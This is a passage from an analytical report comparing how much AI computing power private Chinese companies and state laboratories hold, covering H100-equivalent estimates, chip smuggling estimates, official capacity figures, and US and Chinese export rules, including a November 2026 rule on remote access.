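# Who holds China's AI computing power: private companies and state laboratories compared

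## How AI computing power is counted, and how much China has

Chinese AI developers get their computing power from two pools. Private companies mostly use chips from the American company Nvidia, which they own or rent. The main ones are ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the online retailer and cloud provider Alibaba, the games and messaging group Tencent and the model developer DeepSeek. State laboratories, city governments, public supercomputing centres and the state telecom operators rely largely on Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend family. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the size of each pool helps show whether those export controls work and whom they affect.

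Nobody publishes a register of China's AI chips. Estimates of the national total for the end of 2025 range from about 1.1 million to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each estimate includes, and much less from disagreement about the facts.

### What the chips do, and who holds them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying other numbers by those weights. In training, the developer repeatedly feeds text or images through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, often using thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers users' requests, and its weights no longer change. A single request needs only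 a few chips, but requests arrive at all hours.

A company can use chips without owning them by renting time on them from a cloud provider, in China or abroad. It can also own the chips and lease the building that houses them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China's largest cloud-scale company leases a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. That figure measures buildings and power, so it doesn't show who owns the machines inside. It is safest to count only owned chips as holdings and to count rented chips separately. Otherwise the same chip is counted twice, once under the cloud provider and once under its customer.

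This report classes holders as private or state by who controls them. A private company is a firm without a controlling state owner. A state laboratory is a research institute that central or local government founded and mainly funds, such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. A state cluster is a large group of linked AI chips belonging to a government body, a state laboratory or a state-owned company, so a state-owned telecom operator's AI data centres count as state even if its shares trade on a stock exchange. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, uses a similar category, AI computing centres led and built by local governments or state investment platforms, and says these have yet to deliver their full value. Some of these centres rent capacity to private firms, so a count by owner records the chips as state holdings but misses their private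 use.

### The H100-equivalent

The combined computing power of different AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. "8-bit" means that each number occupies eight binary digits. "Dense" means that the figure excludes a mode that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. If a chip cannot perform 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

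ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 count by Aqib Zakaria for a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the same unit. Three chips matter most for China:

| Chip | Rated 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 (the yardstick) | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,520 | 0.77 |

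The Nvidia speeds come from the company's specifications. The Ascend speed follows from ChinaTalk's conversion of 650,000 chips into 498,971 H100e.

The unit understates the H20's value for inference. Nvidia designed this chip for China after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed, and gave it slow arithmetic but very fast memory. Memory speed matters for inference because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H100, which moves about 3.35 terabytes per second, can read them about 48 times a second, so a single user can get at most about 48 tokens a second. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to 57. Operators serve many users at once and share each reading among them, which makes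 arithmetic speed matter more, so the H20 doesn't win every comparison. But 0.15 is plainly the wrong number for inference, and ChinaTalk concedes that the H20 is arguably the stronger of the two chips for that work.

China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e in the national total but would count as about 1.8 million if measured by memory speed. No single figure for China's computing power can be right for both training and inference, and H100e is much closer to a measure of training.

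The count also uses rated performance, the speed on a chip's specification sheet. Software, memory size and the links between chips affect how fast a cluster actually runs, and Ascend chips in particular may fall well short of their ratings.

### Counting the chips

Zakaria's method is to count every chip that reached Chinese users, by whatever route.

| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
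| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented remotely, outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count because Nvidia and its rival AMD are public companies whose accounts show roughly what they sold to China. Zakaria counts about 198,000 A100s from before the first controls, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s (versions with slower links between chips) from the year that followed, and then the H20s. The H800 counts as a full H100e, so one year of H800 sales supplied a quarter of the legal total from a small number of chips. The entry for AMD's MI308X looks odd because ChinaTalk describes the chip as the equivalent of the H20 but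 converts it at 0.66 H100e, more than four times the H20's rate. The count includes only 32,500 MI308Xs, so using the lower rate would barely change the total.

Huawei's 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips account for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designs. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head follows with 70,500 H100e, then Cambricon with 44,000, and Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with about 26,000 each. Some of the smaller entries stop at June 2025, and Zakaria leaves out makers that publish no specifications.

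Remote rental is the largest entry and the least certain. Zakaria listed known or reported projects, the biggest being a ByteDance cluster with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and added Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. He gave each a range of possible sizes, applied a guessed multiplier for undiscovered arrangements, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and records the spread of results. The customers he could name are private companies, so most of this capacity should be counted as private and rented, whatever the true total is.

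The usefulness of that capacity is disputed. ChinaTalk argues that the delay over long distances probably rules out large-scale training on it. A reader replied under the article that delay is no great obstacle and that rules against sending Chinese user data abroad matter more. The reader has the better case, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building, and a developer giving instructions from Beijing can wait a fraction of a second. By October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a trade-press report drawing on the South China Morning Post, again put remote access at about 1 million H100e for the year and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2.8 million figure covers only rented chips and matches Zakaria's total by coincidence.

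The low ends of the four estimates add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million. The published range for the total is therefore close to what would result if every estimate erred in the same direction. If the errors are even partly independent, a true 90% range would be narrower. The total may therefore be somewhat more reliable than its published range implies, although the individual entries are less reliable than their precise figures make them appear.

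### Smuggled chips

The smuggling estimates derive from the same source, a 2025 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 controlled chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. It multiplied the number of vendors that journalists had found by a guess at how many chips each one sold. On that estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%.

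Zakaria used the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips as if each were worth one H100, although it included slower A100s. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e. For 2025, he ran his own simulation and got a median of 312,000. Such estimates are fragile. The median was 240,000 before news broke of a single case, an alleged scheme by people at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to China.

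Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated smuggled computing power in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. It lowered this total to account for false or overstated allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100e. On the Chinese side, it used a more elaborate version of the CNAS vendor model, which gave about 700,000 H100e.

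Blending the two produced a median of 660,000 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's figure exceeds ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100e. The numbers of chips are close, at roughly 466,000 and 378,000, but I would not read much into the agreement, since both resale models are derived from CNAS's. The indictments are better evidence, but they support a minimum near 300,000 only if most of the allegations are true. Later customs evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page lists a September 2026 analysis in which trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia alone.

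No one knows who bought them. Grey-market vendors sell to anyone who pays, and neither estimate separates private buyers from state buyers.

### A cross-check from demand

A day after Zakaria's count, ChinaTalk published a second one by Nick Corvino, who ignored chip sales and instead estimated how much computing China's AI services must use. He put the inference load at 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest part, about 50,000, comes from business customers calling models through software, which he estimated by assuming that China's usage is 40% of America's. He attributed another 45,000, the figure he trusts least, to surveillance, military-related and industrial uses, and only about 1,000 to hundreds of millions of casual chatbot users.

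Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, such as at night, so Corvino divided the 237,000 by an assumed utilization of 55% and got 431,000. For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised that by half because he suspected that Chinese laboratories understate their use, and extended it to twenty developers, five of them state or military-related. Adding research and other kinds of model brought the year's training to 298 million H100e-hours. If training chips work four months a year at 80% load, each supplies 2,336 hours, so the training would require 128,000 chips. The serving and training chips together come to about 558,000 H100e, his minimum. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

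Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare figures until both had finished, so neither adjusted his answer to match the other's. But their estimates are less independent than this suggests, because Corvino's total depends on the 20% he used in the last step, which he took from conversations and from the range other people propose. Using 10% gives a total of 5.6 million, and using 30% gives 1.9 million. That span covers nearly all of Zakaria's range, so Corvino's method could have supported almost any supply-side estimate.

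That step has a more serious problem. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because Corvino had divided by 55% and assumed that the training machines were unused for eight months of the year. On his own figures, about 271,000 chips are working at a given moment, made up of the 237,000 on inference and another 34,000 on training if the training hours are spread evenly over the year. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives a stock of 1.4 million, half the published figure. The match at 2.8 million seems to depend on counting idle time twice.

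Using an official utilisation figure would lower the estimate further. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that the industry ministry puts the utilisation of computing facilities at 71.4%. Dividing Corvino's 558,000 by that rate would give China under 800,000 H100e, fewer than ChinaTalk counts in Chinese-designed chips alone. But the ministry's rate covers computing facilities of every kind, and a facility can be in use while many of its AI chips sit idle, so the rate can't simply replace the 20%. The demand-side estimate helps show what the chips are for, but it is weak evidence for the total.

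### Why another estimate says 5%

In the same month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of a world total of about 20 million. The two figures are compatible despite the apparent conflict.

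Epoch AI's 5% figure covers chips that Chinese customers own and bought openly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 at about 400,000 H100 equivalents and assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. Epoch AI tracks only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon), so it leaves out Cambricon, T-Head and the other Chinese makers. The 5% also excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI has since added as a separate category. It counts chips rented abroad under the company that owns them, regardless of who uses them.

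On the same scope, ChinaTalk counts 1.16 million H100e from legal imports and Huawei chips, or 5.8% of the world total. Its full count of 2.8 million also includes 204,000 from other Chinese makers, 452,000 from smuggling and 1.03 million from remote rental. Once the scope is the same, the remaining disagreement is mostly about smuggling. More disagreement would be surprising, since Zakaria took his Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

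Shares of the world total also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction on 15 April that cut its world total by about 1 million H100e, or some 5%, which slightly raises every country's share. Growth in the total matters more. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022.

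In Epoch AI's data, "China" covers chips bought by companies based in the People's Republic, and Epoch AI states that the label does not mean government ownership. ByteDance's chips are counted together with those of a city computing centre, and Epoch AI has left the breakdown by customer for later work. ChinaTalk divides its total by how the chips arrived, which is only a clue to who holds them.

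### The official totals

The Chinese government publishes its own figure for "intelligent computing capacity" in exaflops. One exaflops is a billion billion operations per second, but the figure means little without the number format, because most AI chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reports the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, in FP16, meaning 16-bit numbers. Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives the June 2026 total as 2,185 exaflops, also in FP16.

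*Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (Global Times, 2026) describes a cluster that provides 11,000 petaflops from more than 10,000 Ascend 910C chips. This figure probably refers to 16-bit computing. If the chip's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as is usual, reaching 11,000 petaflops would take about 14,500 chips in 16-bit, which fits the reported chip count, but only 7,200 in 8-bit.

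An H100 is rated at 0.99 petaflops for dense 16-bit computation, so each exaflops in the official figures equals about 1,010 H100e. The table also shows what the totals would mean if the label were wrong.

| Date | Official total (exaflops) | H100e if 16-bit, as labelled | H100e if 8-bit | H100e if 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million | 3.2 million |
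| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million | 1.0 million | 3.8 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million | 4.4 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | 5.2 million |

The 32-bit column uses the H100's fast 32-bit mode, which runs at half its 16-bit speed. The 8-bit column also applies if data-centre operators copied 16-bit speeds for the zero-skipping mode into their returns. Chip makers often advertise these speeds, which are double the normal ones, so the true totals would be about half the reported ones.

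The 16-bit reading agrees best with the chip counts. ChinaTalk's three routes that end in China add up to 1.8 million H100e for the end of 2025, and the official total gives 1.6 million on this reading. The 8-bit reading would give 0.8 million, which is less than the total for legal imports and Huawei chips alone. This agreement is stronger evidence than the one between ChinaTalk's two articles, because the ministry did not need Epoch AI's sales estimates. The comparison is still rough, because the official figure should cover chips installed in data centres while ChinaTalk counts chips sold, and it is not known whether operators report smuggled chips.

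The 2.6 million figure for September 2026 is also not directly comparable with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which describes an earlier date and includes chips abroad. An older official count, in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, excluded even Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so the current official count is very unlikely to include rented machines in Malaysia.

*我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives the September 2026 total as 146% above the year before, which puts September 2025 at about 1,050 exaflops. The total then rose by about 540 exaflops in the last three months of 2025, more than in any of the three quarters that followed. Perhaps operators switched on many chips that autumn, or perhaps the ministry began counting facilities it had previously missed. State bodies also report different totals. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the director of the National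 Institute of Data Development as giving 2,400 exaflops for June 2026, a tenth more than the ministry, although both series start from 1,590 exaflops six months earlier.

The ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaflops for 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). At 16-bit precision, that is about 9.9 million H100e, half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of less than 40% a year, much slower than the current pace.

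## The American and Chinese rules on who may buy which chips

The United States restricts which AI chips Nvidia and its rivals may sell to China, and since the summer of 2025 Beijing has also restricted which ones Chinese customers may buy. For most of the period between October 2022 and April 2025, private Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia chips good enough for serious AI work, but several state supercomputing centres could not.

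### How the American controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. It sets technical limits, and a seller needs a licence to send any chip above them to China. Until 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for chips as fast as the H100, which amounted to a ban on those chips. A seller also needs a licence to supply an organisation on BIS's Entity List, even with products that anyone else in China may buy freely.

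Since October 2023 the main technical measure has been total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. This offsets the speed a chip gains by working with shorter numbers. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832, and one H100e corresponds to about 15,800 TPP. The TPP figures below are calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

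| Nvidia chip | TPP | Position of a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Free to buy until the October 2023 rule |
| H800 | 15,832 | Free to buy until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free to buy until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | Licence considered case by case since January 2026 |

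### From the A100 to the H200

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100 and H100 reached both limits. Nvidia made versions with the same processing speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second, and sold them as the A800 and H800. Slower links slow training because the chips in a cluster constantly exchange partial results, but engineers can arrange the work to reduce that traffic. For about a year, private companies could therefore get the H100's full 8-bit speed by buying the H800.

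BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales. BIS announced the rule in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. ST&R's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, describes the changes as an attempt to close loopholes in the first rule. BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test stops makers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling the same technology as smaller chips.

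Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which a stricter limit on performance density began. Chips below 2,400 could have a density of up to 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9. BIS had not limited memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory.

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The US government reversed course in July, when Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. But Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, enough for a few thousand chips, largely because Beijing had begun to discourage purchases.

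Allowing H200 sales to China was a much bigger change. President Trump announced it on 8 December 2025, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) dates both the new rule and an accompanying 25% tariff to 15 January 2026. The tariff applies because each chip must enter the United States for testing before it goes to China. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, so one H200 adds as much to China's H100e total as six or seven H20s.

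Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licence applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100e or nearly 40,000 TPP, exceed the TPP limit. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' units abroad, so a company such as Alibaba has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than for the same chips in a data centre it owns in Malaysia.

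The rule's text in the Federal Register also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the supplier ships to customers in the United States. It requires the buyer to screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, so a private cloud company that imports H200s under these terms can't rent them to a supercomputing centre on the Entity List.

None of these limits stop sellers who ignore them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. If the figure covers only smuggled chips, it is well above the central smuggling estimates of Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, but within their ranges.

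### State bodies on the Entity List

The Entity List is much older than the AI chip controls. BIS began adding China's public supercomputing centres to the list seven years before it restricted the A100.

| Listed since | State bodies |
| --- | --- |
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin |
| June 2019 | Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology |
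| April 2021 | National supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |

BIS acted in 2015 because it believed that the Tianhe supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. It made the 2021 additions to the Entity List because of links to military modernisation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, by contrast, is a civilian research laboratory backed by the city and the science ministry, and it was not on the list at any time while the A800 and H800 were on sale.

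The US Entity List originally left a gap for chips made outside the United States, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. The October 2022 rule closed this gap for 28 listed organisations connected with supercomputing, including the national centres, by requiring suppliers to get a licence before selling them chips made anywhere with American technology. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek were not on the list while Nvidia was selling the A800, H800 and H20, so they could buy all three. The supercomputing centres needed a licence, which BIS was very unlikely to grant.

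BIS adds organisations to the Entity List for activities that it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy, not for state ownership itself. It has listed firms with no controlling state owner, including the facial-recognition company SenseTime in 2019 and the model developer Zhipu in January 2025. An unlisted university or city data centre faced the same American limits as a private company, so the Entity List can't be the only reason state clusters use Ascend chips so heavily.

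A listing also did not stop every purchase. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents in January 2024 and found that universities and state institutes had continued to obtain restricted Nvidia chips through little-known suppliers. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the list, bought six A100s in May 2023. Six chips are enough for a research project but too few to noticeably change the national count. Larger purchases that a buyer wanted to hide would probably not appear in public tenders.

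Another rule from October 2022 applies to machines rather than owners. BIS requires a licence for American technology going into a Chinese supercomputer that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit or 200 petaflops in 32-bit calculations within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 is rated at 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them would reach the second limit if they fit within that space. In principle, the rule could apply to a large private AI cluster as much as to a national supercomputing centre. A private company could avoid it by spreading its racks over a larger space, but a centre on the Entity List would still face its own restriction.

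BIS also issued a rule in September 2025 to extend listings to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. This could matter where a laboratory or state group holds its computers through a separate company. BIS (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability Rules* lists a 2026 notice that extends the suspension. For now, the list doesn't cover a subsidiary merely because its parent is on it.

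### Beijing's restrictions

Chinese officials have published very little about their limits on foreign AI chips. They convey these limits mostly in meetings and private notices, so most of the evidence comes from news reports that cite unnamed people. In one exception, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publicly announced on 31 July 2025 that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip contained a backdoor.

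In August, Bloomberg reported on notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and Reuters reported that officials had questioned large internet companies about their purchases. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia's sales figures support these reports. The company had permission to sell H20s but said that large orders did not materialise. That would be surprising if Chinese buyers had been free to choose.

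The restriction on state data centres was stricter. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported on 5 November 2025 that Chinese authorities had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. If the report is right, finished state data centres could keep their Nvidia chips, so older state clusters may contain more American hardware than new ones.

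It is unclear how widely this order applied. Reuters reported that most Chinese data centres had received some kind of state support, but did not make clear which of them counted as state-funded. The order could apply only to city computing centres, or also to private data centres that had received local subsidies. It most affects private companies that rent from a city centre, because the centre's funding could determine which chips they can use.

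Beijing first blocked imports of the H200 and then allowed some. In mid-January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had been told not to admit the chip and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. The news site The Information reported that approval would be limited to special cases such as university research. At the end of the month, according to Reuters, Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. DeepSeek also received approval, subject to conditions that the state planning agency was still settling.

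If all of those chips arrived, they would add more than 400,000 H100e, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's total for every legal import up to the end of 2025. But in late February Nvidia said that it had received no revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. Neither government publishes deliveries, so there is no firm figure for the number of H200s in China by December 2026. Because approved chips may not have been delivered, the 400,000 should not be included in any count of holdings.

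The reported exception for research would have let university laboratories import H200s when internet companies could not. Two weeks later, however, the reported approvals went to internet companies. It is less clear how the rules apply to state laboratories, because the November 2025 order was based on how data centres were funded, not on what kind of institution used them. A laboratory building a new cluster with public money would presumably have to buy domestic chips, while a university buying a few servers for an existing laboratory might not.

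### How Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad

American law allowed a Chinese company to use chips over a network even when it barred the company from buying them. The chips stayed where they were, and the company received only the results of their calculations. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion, which held that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud services fell outside the export regulations. BIS confirmed the position in 2014.

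An American or Malaysian operator bought H100s or Blackwells for a data centre in Malaysia. BIS wasn't enforcing a licence requirement on the shipment, because the destination wasn't China and the buyer wasn't Chinese. The operator then rented the machines to a Chinese customer, who sent in its data and program over the network. The law didn't treat either step as an export of the chips to China.

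BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, explains that since 17 November 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company's data centre is, including in Malaysia. In January 2025 BIS had moved this requirement into a section rewritten by a new worldwide rule, and in May 2025 it said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Some exporters evidently wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS therefore confirmed that it still applied, but added that data-centre operators otherwise complying with the regulations could continue to run the chips they already had.

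That worldwide rule, which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule, would have made renting much harder. It divided countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Each country in the middle tier, which included Malaysia, would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting roughly 1 million H100e abroad by the end of 2025. Some operators could have obtained exemptions, but rentals on that scale seem unlikely to have developed in a few Southeast Asian countries if BIS had enforced the quotas.

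State bodies could also rent chips. Reuters found tenders in 2024 in which Shenzhen University paid about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) for access to A100 and H100 servers through Amazon's cloud. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute founded by the provincial government, planned to spend a similar sum on Amazon's services. These amounts are tiny beside the private deals in Malaysia, but the 2009 opinion did not distinguish between universities and companies such as ByteDance.

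### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The House of Representatives had already tried to close this route in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by a wide margin (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS (2026) then announced an interim final rule in a release dated 15 November, put the text on public display the next day and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The release states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

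BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company. The licence still applies to the hardware, so the rule is less direct than AIAIAI.FYI's summary that BIS now treats remote access as an export. According to Wiley, the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

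The supplier or operator has to obtain the licence, rather than the Chinese customer. The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group of about twenty that includes China, Russia and Iran. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and whether the customer gets access directly or through an intermediary. An operator that bought its chips for other customers and later turns them over to a Chinese one needs a licence at that point. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some rentals may continue.

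"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as one. Measured by TPP, the limit equals 758 H100s or about 300 Blackwells. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity is more than 1,300 times the limit.

A developer could still do useful work below the threshold. Running continuously, 758 H100s would take about five months to supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training V3, assuming the same efficiency. That is slow for a company competing at the frontier, and newer models may need far more chip-hours. An operator might also try to serve several Chinese customers from separate sites, each below the limit. Whether those sites count as linked will depend on how BIS interprets the term. Morrison Foerster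 suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and how sites are combined under it.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems may be a larger opening. These programs choose which videos or products to show a user, and BIS says that online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same security threat when they run them. ByteDance and Alibaba run them on a huge scale. The same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer's programs do. This is hard to check without inspecting the customer's work, which cloud customers usually resist.

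Existing rentals have a 90-day grace period, and an operator that was already supplying a Chinese company above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Shipments already on the way when the rule appeared have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, if they meet the conditions. The stated penalty for violations is "future export restrictions". Losing future Nvidia shipments would be serious for a growing cloud company, but an operator planning to run its present machines until they wear out has less reason to comply.

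The same rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement, though Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says they must file monthly reports to qualify. The exemption does not cover the remote-access requirement. An American cloud company could therefore bring Blackwells into Johor to serve European customers without a licence, but would need one to rent more than about 300 of them to ByteDance. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips.

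The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements on the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". This matters to operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed contracts with Chinese customers. The firm also sees unresolved questions about how the recommender exemption fits with the 90-day deadline. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, less than a month before that deadline, and could change the rule afterwards.

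Private companies were the first to report consequences. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) quotes Alibaba as warning on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion abroad. By 5 December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run more inference abroad. That would fit the threshold, since inference is much easier to split into small, unconnected installations than a large training run is. China's Commerce Ministry had warned of countermeasures on 17 November (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

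## ByteDance: the largest private buyer

ByteDance is probably the largest private buyer of AI chips in China, although one count for 2024 put Tencent level with it. It also seems to rent more AI computing power abroad than it owns, so it probably has more to lose from the November 2026 rule than any other Chinese company. ByteDance is not publicly traded and does not publish its chip holdings, so estimates have to start from analysts' counts, press reports that cite unnamed people, and satellite images of data centres.

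Many of the published figures describe orders, plans or total capital spending. Capital spending also pays for buildings, power equipment and the ordinary servers that store and deliver video, so it can't be converted directly into a number of AI chips.

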